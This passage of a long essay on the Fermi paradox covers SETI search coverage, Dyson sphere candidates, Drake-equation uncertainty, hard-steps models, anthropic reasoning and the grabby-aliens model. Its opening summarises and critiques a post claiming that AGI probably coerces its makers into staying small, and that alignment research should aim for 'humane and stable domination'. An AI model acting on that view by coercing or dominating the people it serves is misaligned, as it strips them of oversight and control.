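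AGI could do this by killing its makers, persuading them to stay small or forcing them to. The post considers persuasion the least likely, because it would have to work on everyone forever. Killing them would not be enough, since the AI would also have to choose to stay small itself. That leaves coercion as the most likely explanation. The post concludes that AI that helps people pursue their own ambitions without dominating them probably does not lead to lasting success, because otherwise "the sky would look different". It recommends that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, aim for a humane and stable form of domination.

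One critic replies that there are no traces of large AI civilisations either, so whether machines dominate their makers is a separate question. The machines might destroy themselves in wars or accidents, or keep a low profile to hide from others. The critic adds that the searches may be too poor, since astronomers long failed to find planets outside the Solar System. A defender of the post answers that without domination, the silence needs two explanations, one for the makers and one for their machines. A dominant AI could have consistent preferences and enforce them on everyone, so one explanation would be enough.

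The defence is right that domination simplifies the explanation, but this does little to make a silent sky more likely. Suppose makers and machines each have a 90 percent chance of choosing to stay small. If both must do so, 81 percent of civilisations are quiet, which leaves an average of 190 loud ones in every 1,000. If only the machines' choice matters, the average is 100. In either case, it is practically impossible for all 1,000 to be quiet.

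The argument depends on AGI on almost every world regarding open-ended expansion as dangerous or wrong. The post describes what would follow if AGI converged on that view, but gives little reason to expect this. A dominant AI that wanted more energy or more computers could expand faster than its makers, and nobody could stop it. Unless nearly all dominant AIs prefer to stay small, the silence is poor evidence that civilisations end in domination, and better evidence that there were never 1,000 civilisations.

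The post is also too quick to set aside the possibility that humanity is first. If intelligent life is so rare that most regions of the universe produce it once or never, then it would be normal for an intelligent species to see no others, and being first would not require arising before many others.

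## Which explanations the silence favours

If intelligent life is rare enough, the sky will be silent regardless of how governments or machines behave. How strongly the silence supports this explanation depends on which civilisations astronomers would have detected by now, and on how likely it was, before considering the silence, that intelligent life is so rare.

### What radio searches have covered

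A telescope finds a signal only if it looks in the right direction, at the right frequency, at the right time and with enough sensitivity. In *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018) combined these and other requirements into an eight-dimensional "cosmic haystack" and calculated how much of it large radio surveys had covered. They considered transmitters at least as powerful as the planetary radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, out to about 33,000 light-years. The surveys had covered about 6 parts in 10¹⁸ of the haystack, which is like searching a large hot tub's worth of water (about 8,000 litres) out of all Earth's oceans.

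Other estimates are also tiny. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) reports a range from 5 parts in 10²⁶ to 1.5 parts in 10¹⁸, depending on whether transmitters last 100 years or 3 billion. *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (2026) reports that a new survey with the Allen Telescope Array in California would cover at most about 3 parts in 10²⁰ when complete.

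These figures show that searches have left plenty of room for undetected signals, but not that any exist. *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) points out that the haystack counts every part of the search space equally, however unlikely a signal there may be, and gives great weight to high frequencies. A search that has covered very little of this space may still have covered most of the places where a signal was likely.

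A survey can also limit the share of stars that have a transmitter. In ten years of searches at the University of California, Los Angeles, the Green Bank Telescope picked up radio emissions from the directions of more than 70,000 stars. All of the roughly 100 million candidate signals came from human technology, as Margot (2026), in *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches*, reports. If n stars show no signal, then with 95 percent confidence the share of stars with a detectable transmitter is below about

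$$\frac{3}{n \, \eta \, D}$$

where η is the chance that the software notices a detectable signal and D is the fraction of the time that the transmitter points at Earth. Counting only stars within 20,000 light-years, and with η at 94 percent and D at 100 percent, Margot obtains a limit of 6.3 stars in 100,000. If the whole Galaxy is similar, about 6 million transmitters could still exist. If they pointed at Earth only 1 percent of the time, the limit would be 100 times weaker. And at 20,000 light-years, the search can detect only transmitters more than 2,000 times as powerful as Arecibo's radar.

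Many human transmitters now spread their power over a wide band of frequencies, which searches for pure tones miss. In *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, Croft (2026) searched a radio survey of the sky for such signals and found no convincing candidate within about 330 light-years. But a steady transmitter at a typical star in the sample could emit up to 400 million watts per hertz without being detected. Croft cites an estimate that Earth leaks about 400 watts per hertz, so an exact copy of Earth around any of these stars would have gone unnoticed. The same estimate gives about 400,000 watts per hertz for a civilisation that uses as much energy as all the sunlight reaching its planet, which is still a thousand times too faint.

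### Searches for large structures

Loud civilisations should be easier to find, because using a lot of energy produces a lot of waste heat. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) used data from NASA's WISE satellite to look for this heat, which would appear as infrared light, in about 100,000 galaxies. No galaxy contained a civilisation that turned more than 85 percent of its starlight into heat. In 50 galaxies, the infrared light was strong enough that a civilisation could be converting more than half of the starlight, but dust around young stars can also produce infrared light this strong.

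This limit is weak, as Wright and colleagues say. A civilisation that used a tenth of its galaxy's starlight, the output of billions of stars, could still have escaped notice. Hanson's frontier colonists, who leave most starlight unused, could also have gone unnoticed. But the survey makes it unlikely that species commonly grow until they capture nearly all the light in their galaxy.

Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, searched about 5 million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years for Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that collect much of a star's light. They found seven candidates, all small red stars with more infrared light than such stars normally emit. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, reported radio sources close to three of them (A, B and G) and suggested that the extra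 infrared light came from distant, dusty galaxies almost directly behind the stars.

Sharper radio images in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (2025) supported this explanation for candidate G. In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026), Ren, Garrett and colleagues then checked older images of the other six candidates and three new ones. The evidence for a background source was strong for B and C, suggestive for A and marginal for E, F, H and J. They saw no obvious sign of one for D or I.

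Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope have since settled two of these cases. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found a galaxy about one arcsecond from each of D and E that produces the extra infrared light. A Dyson sphere would have been too close to its star for the telescope to separate the two. D had passed the check of older images, so candidate I's extra infrared light may also come from a galaxy.

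The original team had underestimated how often such coincidences occur. By its figures, about 12 stars in a million have a suitable galaxy close behind them. It applied this rate to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at long infrared wavelengths, which gives two or three coincidences. But WISE may detect a star at those wavelengths only because a galaxy lies behind it, so the rate should apply to all 5 million stars, which gives 60 coincidences. Zackrisson and colleagues consider 60 too high, since other checks would have rejected many of these cases, but they think faint dusty galaxies could explain every candidate.

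None of these searches counts against quiet civilisations, and Earth is quiet by the standards of current surveys. Machines in the Solar System might reveal a species that we can't detect in its home system, but Wright and colleagues note that people have hardly looked for them.

### What the lack of contact says about lifetimes

Some researchers have tried to turn the silence into a limit on how long civilisations last. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, assume that the Galaxy has a million Earth-like planets, each habitable for 5 billion years, and that a fraction f of them produce one technological species. The expected number of such species alive at any moment is then

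$$N = 10^6 \times f \times \frac{L}{5 \times 10^9}$$

With f equal to 1, N is L divided by 5,000. If humanity is the only technological species alive now, N should be no more than about one, so L should be no more than about 5,000 years.

The limit depends almost entirely on the assumptions. Rahvar and Rouhani consider anything from 100,000 to 10 million planets plausible, which puts the limit anywhere from 50,000 years down to 500. If only one planet in a thousand produces a technological species, the limit rises to 5 million years. They accept that a smaller f allows species to last longer, and that species lasting up to about 100,000 years might overlap without finding each other. The limit doesn't apply to the survivors in the final exam argument, because quiet species make no contact.

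Rahvar and Rouhani also claim that astronomers can now see everything that happened in the Galaxy during the past 100,000 years. This is a mistake, because astronomers see each star only as it was when its light left. If a civilisation 50,000 light-years away began broadcasting 20,000 years ago, its first signals will not reach Earth for another 30,000 years. *Quantifying the Fermi paradox via passive SETI* (2025) uses a geometrical model of signals to set an upper limit of about a thousand communicating civilisations, unless new ones arise much less often than once a year. The limit is higher if signals have reached Earth unnoticed.

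### Why a high average can go with an empty galaxy

People usually fill in the Drake equation with one best guess for each factor. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that this habit creates most of the puzzle.

Suppose the chance of a civilisation arising at any given star is the product of nine factors, each anywhere from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each factor is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars this gives an average of 100 civilisations, and the chance of there being none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But several of the factors might be very small at once. When Sandberg and colleagues drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21 percent of the time. The average was still 100, because a few galaxies with very many civilisations offset the many with almost none.

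The blog Slate Star Codex explains the point with a coin toss in which God creates 10 billion alien civilisations on heads and none on tails. The average number of civilisations is 5 billion, yet nobody should be surprised to find none.

For their main estimate, Sandberg and colleagues replaced the best guesses with ranges that reflect what scientists know. They let the rate of star formation vary from 1 to 100 stars a year, the share of inhabited planets that develop intelligence from 0.001 to 1, the share of intelligent species that become detectable from 0.01 to 1, and L from 100 years to 10 billion. Within each range, they treated every factor of ten as equally likely.

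The origin of life has by far the widest range. If r is the expected number of times that life starts on a habitable planet, the chance that it starts at least once is

$$f_l = 1 - e^{-r}$$

Nobody knows how much of a young planet has suitable chemistry, and Sandberg and colleagues think this alone could change r by 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The reaction rate is even less certain, because it could fall exponentially with the size of the molecules that life needs. So they gave r a bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

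The average number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy came out at 27 million, but the median was only 0.32. The chance that humanity is alone was 52 percent for the Galaxy and 38 percent for the observable universe. When they instead combined estimates that other researchers had published for each factor, the chances were 30 and 10 percent. All these figures describe what people should have expected before looking at the sky. Sandberg and colleagues then updated their main estimate on several versions of the silence:

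| Evidence | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation at 1,000 randomly chosen stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 60 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilisation using most of the light of its galaxy, in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No lasting settlement has ever reached Earth's part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

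Evidence from radio searches does little to favour one explanation over another. The absence of alien settlers is strong evidence, but only if we assume that civilisations would normally spread.

The same calculation shows which factors the silence should make people doubt. The median estimate for the share of habitable planets with life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on the evidence, while the median for L, the length of time a civilization stays detectable, falls by slightly more than half at most. Silence is mainly evidence about the factor that was already most uncertain, so Sandberg and colleagues conclude that it is very weak evidence about whether humanity will soon die out.

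### How far to trust the ranges

Sandberg and colleagues raised the median for the origin of life by 10 orders of magnitude and found only a minor effect on the result. The width of the distribution matters much more. With a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, there is a 33 percent chance that life starts on fewer than one habitable planet in 10²², before anyone considers the silence. With a standard deviation of 5, that chance would be about one in 200,000, and humanity would almost certainly not be alone in the observable universe. The chance of being alone in the Galaxy would fall less, from 52 percent to roughly 30 percent.

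Life's early start on Earth might be a reason to prefer the narrower range. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?*, note that Earth had plenty of liquid water more than 4 billion years ago and life more than 3.8 billion years ago, which suggests life starts fairly easily. But this is weak evidence, since observers can only find themselves on planets where life did start.

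Biologists also disagree about the later steps. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Mills and colleagues in which no step towards humans had to be improbable, and each became possible when the environment allowed it. Prokopenko and colleagues argue instead that the genetic code and symbolic language were both very hard steps. A genetic code is useless without machinery to read it, but the code also contains the instructions for building that machinery, so the two have to develop together. Prokopenko and colleagues see a similar difficulty in the origin of language. Their argument is a conjecture, and they give no probabilities, but if it is right, the share of inhabited planets that develop intelligence could be far below one in a thousand, the lowest value that Sandberg and colleagues allow.

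The range for detectability matters most to the final exam argument. Sandberg and colleagues set it between 1 and 100 percent, which assumes that at least one intelligent species in a hundred becomes detectable. This rules out from the start the possibility that nearly all of them stay quiet. They admit that their conclusion could change if this factor were radically uncertain.

They also provide a way to correct for it. Let p be the chance that some common cause hides every civilisation, or keeps astronomers from recognising any. Silence then has the probability

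$$p + (1-p) \times P(\text{silence} \mid N)$$

where P(silence | N) is its probability without such a cause. In the version of the model with settlers, setting p at 10 percent lowers the chance of being alone in the Galaxy from 99.6 percent to about 90. Setting it at 50 percent lowers the chance to about 67. Someone who already finds universal quiet plausible should therefore take the silence as much weaker evidence of rarity, but it still isn't evidence against rarity.

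### Four explanations compared

A simpler calculation shows how the silence affects the final exam argument. Suppose that one of four hypotheses is true, and that each starts with a probability of 25 percent: intelligence is rare, or it is common and its civilisations are short-lived, lasting and quiet, or lasting and loud. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of each hypothesis is its old probability times the probability of silence if it is true, divided by the sum of these products for all four.

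If the first three hypotheses guarantee silence and the loud one rules it out, the first three rise to 33 percent each. But the short-lived and quiet hypotheses do not really guarantee silence, because a few exceptions among thousands of species would be enough to break it. Suppose that death has only a 10 percent chance of being universal enough to leave no exceptions, and that the same is true of quiet:

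| Hypothesis | At the start | If the first three guarantee silence | If universal death and universal quiet each have a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is rare | 25% | 33% | 83% |
| Common but short-lived | 25% | 33% | 8% |
| Common, lasting and quiet | 25% | 33% | 8% |
| Common, lasting and loud | 25% | 0% | 0% |

The argument is awkward because the silence, its step 3, is evidence against two of its other premises. The silence lowers the probability of step 1, that many intelligent species arose, from 75 percent to 67 percent in the simple case and 17 percent in the more realistic one. If intelligence is common, the probability of step 5, that not nearly all of these species have ended, falls from two thirds to half, because the silence rules out lasting civilisations that are loud. The probability that both steps are true falls from 50 percent to 33 percent in the simple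 case and 8 percent in the more realistic one.

These results depend on the starting probabilities, but less than one might expect. If rarity starts at only 5 percent and the other hypotheses share the rest equally, rarity still ends at 44 percent when universal death and universal quiet each have a 10 percent chance. Raising the chance of universal quiet to 50 percent in the original calculation gives the quiet hypothesis 31 percent and rarity 63 percent. The quiet hypothesis can end up more probable than rarity only if it starts out more probable.

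In this calculation, rarity is the only explanation that guarantees silence, because "rare" means so rare that humanity sees nobody. Intelligence arising at one star in a billion would not qualify, though most people would call it rare, because the Galaxy would still have produced about 100 civilisations. Sandberg and colleagues give a reason to put a substantial probability on the extreme rarity required here before considering the silence. With a much narrower range of estimates for how often life begins, 25 percent could be too high, especially if the explanation has to account for silence across millions of galaxies.

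The chance of observing silence under the loud hypothesis may also be above zero, because the infrared surveys could have missed a lot. If that chance were 10 percent, the final probability would be 77 percent for rarity and about 8 percent for each of the other three hypotheses.

A defender of the final exam argument could object that it does not require every species to meet the same fate, since some might die and all the others might take control of their evolution and stay at home. Re (2024), in *Fermi Paradox versus Problem of Induction*, rejects mixed explanations of this kind. Re relies on the scientist David Brin's principle that diversity tends to prevail unless something enforces conformity, and concludes that a good explanation of the silence should not depend on the cultures of the species involved.

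Re's conclusion is too strong, because a mixture of species that die out and species that stay quiet would explain the silence in any proportion, as long as no species is loud. A mixture could even be more likely than all species dying out or all staying quiet. But if species differ in whether they survive, they probably differ in other ways too, and a mixed explanation still has to account for why none of the survivors ever chose to expand.

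### Discoveries that would change the odds

Fossils on Mars would be one of the most informative finds. If life had started independently on both Mars and Earth, its origin could hardly be the main part of the Great Filter, and more of the filter would probably lie ahead of humanity. For this reason, Bostrom hoped in "Where Are They?" (2008) that probes would find no life on Mars, writing that "dead rocks and lifeless sands would lift my spirit" (quoted by Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra). The inference holds only if the Martian life is unrelated to life on Earth, because impacts can carry rocks, and perhaps microbes, between the planets.

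How bad the news would be depends on why intelligence might be rare. The table gives rarity 83 percent and the short-lived and quiet hypotheses 8 percent each. If three quarters of the probability of rarity comes from the possibility that life hardly ever starts, an independent origin on Mars would eliminate that part. After rescaling the probabilities to total 100 percent, rarity would fall to 56 percent and the other two would rise to 22 percent each. Fossils of complex animals would lower the probability of rarity further, because they would show that several later steps were easy as well. If only a twentieth of the original 83 percent remained, the same rescaling would put rarity at 20 percent and the other two at 40 percent each.

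If the final exam argument is right, Martian fossils would be less worrying than Bostrom feared. They would make it more likely that civilisations die early, but also, by the same factor, that civilisations survive and stay quiet.

Signs of life in the atmospheres of distant planets could provide similar evidence. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra expect that if a filter lies just ahead of humanity, many planets will have detectable life but few or none will have detectable technology. But astronomers would see the same pattern if life rarely evolved beyond microbes, so the pattern alone would not show that civilisations die or go quiet.

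A confirmed signal from another civilisation would end the silence and nearly rule out the explanation that civilisations are extremely rare, unless one of the few happened to be near us. For the reasons Sagan gave, the sender would probably be old, which would support step 5. A faint beacon from one ancient planetary system, with no colonies around it, would be better evidence for the final exam argument than the silence. It would show that a species can last a very long time without spreading, but not whether control of its evolution was the reason.

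Finding a large artificial structure would confirm that loud civilisations exist and refute step 3. If one of the 5 million stars in Project Hephaistos had a Dyson sphere, and the sample were typical, the Galaxy would contain about 20,000 Dyson spheres. Astronomers would then have to explain why species able to build on that scale had left so many nearby stars alone. Control over their own evolution could explain it, as could the cost of travel or the stalled frontiers that Landis described.

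The remains of dead civilisations would show more directly than any of these finds whether most civilisations die or go quiet. Ruins around several stars would favour early death. A single ruin would be much weaker evidence, since the final exam argument also implies that some species fail.

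## How being observers ourselves changes the inference

The fact that humans exist does not show that intelligence arises easily. Any species that asks how hard the early steps were must live on a planet where all of them succeeded, whether one planet in ten produces intelligence or only one in 10²². This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can make observations only from places that have produced observers.

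### Carter's hard steps

The timing of human evolution may be more informative than the fact that it happened. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that humans appeared about 5 billion years into the Sun's life of roughly 10 billion. He saw no reason why the usual time for intelligence to evolve should be close to the lifetime of a star, so it is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, humans should have appeared while the Sun was young. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than stars like the Sun last. On most planets, it would not evolve before the star died, and on the few where it did, it would tend to appear late.

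In Carter's model, a hard step is one that would take much longer on average than the time T that a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps within T is proportional to Tⁿ, so doubling T makes completing six hard steps 64 times as likely. On the planets that complete them all, each step takes about T/(n + 1) on average, and about the same time is left after the last one.

These gaps do not depend on how hard the steps are. Suppose a planet like Earth needs five hard steps. A step that takes 100 billion years on average and one that takes 100 trillion would both seem to have taken about 900 million years on the planets that complete all five. Earth's history can therefore help us count the hard steps, but not measure how strong the early filter is.

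Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, estimate the number of hard steps from the timing of life on Earth. They take Earth's habitable period to be about 5.4 billion years. Life appeared after roughly 0.4 billion years, which suggests about 12 hard steps, and 1.1 billion years remain, which suggests about four. Their middle estimate is six. Carter at first proposed only one or two, because he thought life on Earth had another 5 billion years. According to Moore (2022), in a review with the same title, Carter later settled on six steps, which closely match the biological steps on Hanson's list for the Great Filter.

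Doctors use the same model for cancer. A human cancer typically needs six or seven mutations, each very unlikely in any one cell during a lifetime. But a person has about 30 trillion cells, so around 40 percent of people develop cancer. In the same way, many intelligent species could evolve despite the hard steps if there are enough planets.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that any of the steps was hard. They examine five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. The gaps between these steps do fit Carter's model, which predicts fairly even spacing; they average 0.84 billion years. Each step also seems to have happened only once, which biologists usually take as a sign that it was improbable.

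A step might also seem to have happened only once because other lineages took it and died out without a trace. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures about 100 million years ago, separately from plants, and biologists know of only three such species. If they had lived and died a billion years earlier, we wouldn't know they had existed. The first lineage to take a step may also stop others from following. For example, the oxygen from photosynthesis destroyed the kind of atmosphere in which life began.

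Mills and colleagues think the later steps had to wait for a suitable environment. Carter had dismissed this possibility because he could not think of anything that would have caused such a delay. They present their account as a testable alternative and do not claim to have refuted him.

The geological account leaves part of the coincidence unexplained. A geological delay might have lasted 1 billion years or 50 billion, and on Earth it happened to end about a billion years before the planet becomes uninhabitable. If the delay usually outlasts the habitable period, then Earth was lucky after all, and slow geology is an early filter.

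### Grace's argument that the filter lies ahead

Some philosophers think that a person's own existence is evidence about how many observers there are, but two rules for using this evidence give very different results. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from all the observers who actually exist in their reference class, the group of observers they might have been. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), they should give more weight to hypotheses on which more observers in their situation exist.

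*SIA doomsday: The filter is ahead* (Katja Grace, 2010) illustrates SIA with a fair coin toss that creates one person on tails and two on heads. Under SIA, someone who knows only this and that they exist should think heads twice as likely as tails. Under SSA, if the reference class includes only the people the toss creates, heads and tails stay equally likely.

Grace uses SIA to argue that most of the Great Filter lies ahead of humanity. Two hypotheses about a million planets illustrate the argument. On hypothesis A, one planet in a million produces a species that reaches humanity's stage, and every such species expands. On hypothesis B, every planet produces such a species, but only one species in a million expands. Either way there is one loud civilisation, so we could not tell A from B by surveying the sky. But B has a million species in humanity's situation and A has only one, so if the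 two hypotheses start out equally likely, SIA makes B a million times as likely as A.

Before applying SIA, humanity's chance of expanding is about 50 percent, because expansion is certain on A and almost impossible on B. Applying SIA lowers it to about two in a million. Even someone who started out thinking A was a thousand times as likely as B would end up thinking B was a thousand times as likely as A.

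Under SSA, the answer depends on the reference class. Suppose each species has 100 billion members before the point where it might expand.

| Rule and reference class | Odds of B against A |
|---|---|
| SIA | 1,000,000 to 1 |
| SSA, only people at humanity's stage | 1 to 1 |
| SSA, also the 10²⁰ members of an expanded civilisation | about 1,000,000 to 1 |
| SSA, also the 10¹³ members of a smaller expanded civilisation | about 100 to 1 |

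With the narrow class, everyone in it is at humanity's stage under both hypotheses, so being at that stage is no evidence for either. With a wider class, people at humanity's stage are a tiny minority under A, but under B young species are so numerous that finding oneself in one is much less surprising.

Grace (2010) applied three such principles in the thesis *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* and found that all of them can imply a higher risk of extinction than people would otherwise expect, though SSA gives different results for some parameters. In response, Hanson wrote in *Beware future filters* that he had drastically raised his estimate of existential risk and was far more eager to improve humanity's refuges.

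SIA strongly supports step 1 of the final exam argument, that many intelligent species arose. The silence had made that step less likely. In the four-hypothesis calculation, a millionfold difference in the number of species at humanity's stage would cut the probability that intelligent species are rare from 83 percent to about five in a million. But SIA gives no reason to think that the other species are quiet rather than dead, because the same number pass through humanity's stage either way.

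### Replies to Grace

People often use SIA to answer the doomsday argument, another argument for pessimism. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live. Under SSA, being among the first 100 billion or so is a thousand times as likely if the total is smaller. SIA gives a thousand times as much weight to the larger total, so the two effects cancel. As *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* notes, this answer does not work against Grace's argument. If the filter is late, more species reach humanity's stage, so SIA favors a late filter, and no opposing effect cancels this.

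*SIA won't doom you*, whose author at first accepted Grace's argument, makes the more promising reply that the argument ignores what people know about the age of the Galaxy. If a million species have reached humanity's stage recently, none has had time to spread far, and the sky can be silent without any late filter. SIA would favour such a world just as strongly as B. The reply works only if hardly any species arose much earlier, so it needs to explain why intelligence became common only recently. Another sceptic, in *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?*, withdrew a different objection and concluded that Grace's argument works after all.

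Simulations could also remove the preference for B. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* points out that an expanded civilisation might simulate enormous numbers of people who believe they live at humanity's stage. If the one loud civilisation on each hypothesis simulates 10²⁰ of them, B has only about 0.1 percent more people in humanity's apparent situation than A, so SIA hardly distinguishes the two. Anyone who accepts this reply should also believe they are almost certainly in a simulation, in which case the silent sky may be simulated too.

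Some people will reasonably distrust a rule that gives million-to-one odds about distant planets without anyone looking at them, but SSA has a similar problem.

### Olum's missing large civilisation

Olum's *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* argues that humans should expect to belong to a huge civilisation. Olum starts from SSA and says that the problem arises without counting merely possible observers, though some accounts present it as an objection to SIA. The leading theory of the early universe predicts an infinite universe, in which some civilisations must have filled their galaxies. With a billion suitable planets and 10 billion people on each, such a civilisation has 10¹⁹ members. Even if 90 percent of civilisations are small, only about one person in 100 million belongs to a small one, as humans do.

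Olum considers ten possible solutions and finds most of them weak. One is to treat humanity as a typical civilisation, so that large civilisations count no more than small ones. Olum compares this to an experiment that assigns people to equal numbers of groups of 10 and groups of 1,000. Each participant should expect to be in a large group, and nothing the members later discuss among themselves changes that. Another is that members of advanced civilisations might be too different from humans to share a reference class with them, but surely some civilisation could expand without changing its members so much. Olum prefers to combine several causes, since nine obstacles that each stop 90 percent of civilisations would leave one in a billion.

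This does not clearly support the final exam argument, because a species that stays at home and never fills a galaxy can still have a vast number of members if it lasts. If a planet supports 10 billion people at a time for a billion years, and each person lives 100 years, it has 10¹⁷ inhabitants in total, about a million times as many as all the humans born so far. If one species in ten passed the exam in this way, only about one person in 100,000 would live in a species as young as humanity. Under SSA with a wide reference class, humanity's youth is therefore evidence that hardly any species pass.

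Large civilisations might also be mostly in the future. *Too Early?*, a 2005 reply, looks for a solution in the link between the history of civilisations and the astrophysical history of the Galaxy. For example, if exploding stars made most of the Galaxy uninhabitable until recently, no civilisation may have had time to fill it yet. This helps only if the reference class excludes people not yet born. Olum thinks including them would make the conflict worse.

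### The loud-aliens model

Hanson and colleagues think that loud civilisations exist and are already spreading, but that their light has not reached Earth. They model what they call "grabby" civilisations, which expand in all directions at the same constant speed and stop only where they meet one another. These civilisations visibly change the space they control and prevent species like humanity from arising there.

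The case for the model begins with how early humans appeared. About 95 percent of stars last longer than the Sun, some about 2,000 times as long. If planets around these stars can support intelligent life, life there has far more time to complete the hard steps. If there are six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to produce intelligent life. In that case, most intelligent species should appear in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that if planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, humans are among the earliest 1 percent in nearly every version of their model.

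Loud civilisations would explain why we arose early, because once they have filled the universe, no new species can arise under an empty sky. Any species that sees an empty sky must have arisen before then.

The model has only three parameters, and each comes from something people can observe:

- The power n determines how steeply the chance of a loud civilisation appearing rises with time. Hanson and colleagues base it on the number of hard steps in Earth's history and consider values from 3 to 12 plausible.
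- A timescale determines how common these civilisations are. If humanity ever became loud, it would probably do so within 10 million years, which is almost immediately on this scale. Hanson and colleagues therefore treat today's date as a random draw from the dates at which loud civilisations begin. They argue that the date is informative even if humanity never expands.
- The speed of expansion comes from the silence. Slow civilisations would look huge in the sky long before they arrived, and nobody has seen one. Hanson and colleagues conclude that they expand at more than half the speed of light.

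Fast expansion makes silence likely because a fast civilisation arrives soon after its light. If one started expanding a billion light-years away at half the speed of light, its frontier would reach Earth a billion years after its first light, ignoring the expansion of the universe. At 90 percent of the speed of light, the gap would be only about 110 million years. Aaronson, in *Once we can see them, it's too late*, describes this gap as a tiny window in which a search could succeed. Most species that can still look for aliens live before that first light reaches them.

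Hanson and colleagues estimate that loud civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and that humanity's descendants could meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now. If these estimates are right, the final exam argument fails at its first step, because many species may have arisen and expanded without any control over their evolution, but too late or too far away for humans to see them.

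The model implies that the better humanity's chance of becoming loud, the fewer quiet neighbours we should expect. Let R be the number of quiet civilisations for every one that becomes loud. With n at six and quiet civilisations lasting a million years, R must exceed 10 million for us to expect even one other to be active in the Milky Way now. For us to expect that one has ever existed here, R must exceed 10,000. In a Twitter poll by one of the team, the median guess for humanity was about 2.5, which implies a 40 percent chance of becoming loud and is far below both thresholds.

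The species in the final exam argument last much longer than a million years, which lowers the R needed for a living neighbour. The needed R is inversely proportional to lifetime, so it is about 100,000 if quiet species last 100 million years. Even if they never die, R must be about 10,000. At most one species in 10,000 could then become loud, so control would have to keep nearly all survivors quiet.

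Hanson and colleagues assume that people would notice a loud civilisation's territory if its light had reached Earth. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* disputes this, arguing that their model limits how many expanding civilisations there are but does not show that they are easy to see. Hanson and colleagues accept that the changes civilisations make to their territory might be subtle. In that case, astronomers can no longer infer the speed of expansion from the silence, and they might find the long circular borders of these territories across the sky.

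Aaronson raises the deeper difficulty that if loud civilisations will eventually contain trillions of times as many experiences as young species, it is odd to be in a young species at all. Hanson takes humanity's situation as given and explains only its timing. This amounts to using the self-sampling assumption (SSA) with a narrow reference class, which avoids Olum's problem without solving it.

### Cook's replication

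Tristan Cook tested how much depends on such choices in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. Cook used eight parameters, including the difficulty of the hard steps and how long planets can stay habitable, and began with three sets of assumptions about how easily intelligence arises. After taking into account humanity's date and the absence of visible loud civilisations, the chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe was:

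| Rule | Optimistic start | Middle | Pessimistic start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| SSA, observers in civilisations not yet loud | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |

The choice between SIA and SSA matters far more here than the starting assumptions. In the world that best fits the evidence under both SIA and the narrower version of SSA, only about 2.5 percent of civilisations like humanity's become loud. That world still has about 7,000 loud civilisations in a volume the size of the observable universe, and their light will probably take about another 1.5 billion years to reach Earth. SSA nonetheless favours an empty universe, because Cook's starting assumptions give such worlds more weight. Cook's model also assumes that at least 1 percent of civilisations become loud, so it excludes anything as extreme as hypothesis B.

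Hanson and colleagues had implicitly used the narrower SSA, yet they found many loud civilisations, whereas Cook finds that we are probably alone. Cook explains the difference by arguing that our own planet is evidence against the assumptions that make humans look early. If intelligence needed many hard steps and planets could stay habitable for trillions of years, a typical species would live on one of those long-lived planets. Humans live on a short-lived one, which suggests that there are few hard steps or that long-lived planets are unsuitable. In either case, humanity is not especially early, and no deadline is needed to explain when we appeared.

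Hanson replied in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* that his team had always accepted these two alternatives, and that a deadline is a third. He objected that Cook's main assumptions put the typical limit on habitability at about 10 billion years, although the median planet lasts about 5,000 billion. Cook had also tried a limit centred on 500 billion years, and still found about a 60 percent chance that there was less than one loud civilisation in a volume the size of the observable universe. Hanson's objection therefore weakens Cook's result without reversing it. But Cook agrees that SSA favours many loud civilisations if planets around long-lived stars can definitely support advanced life. Astronomers may eventually be able to determine whether they can.

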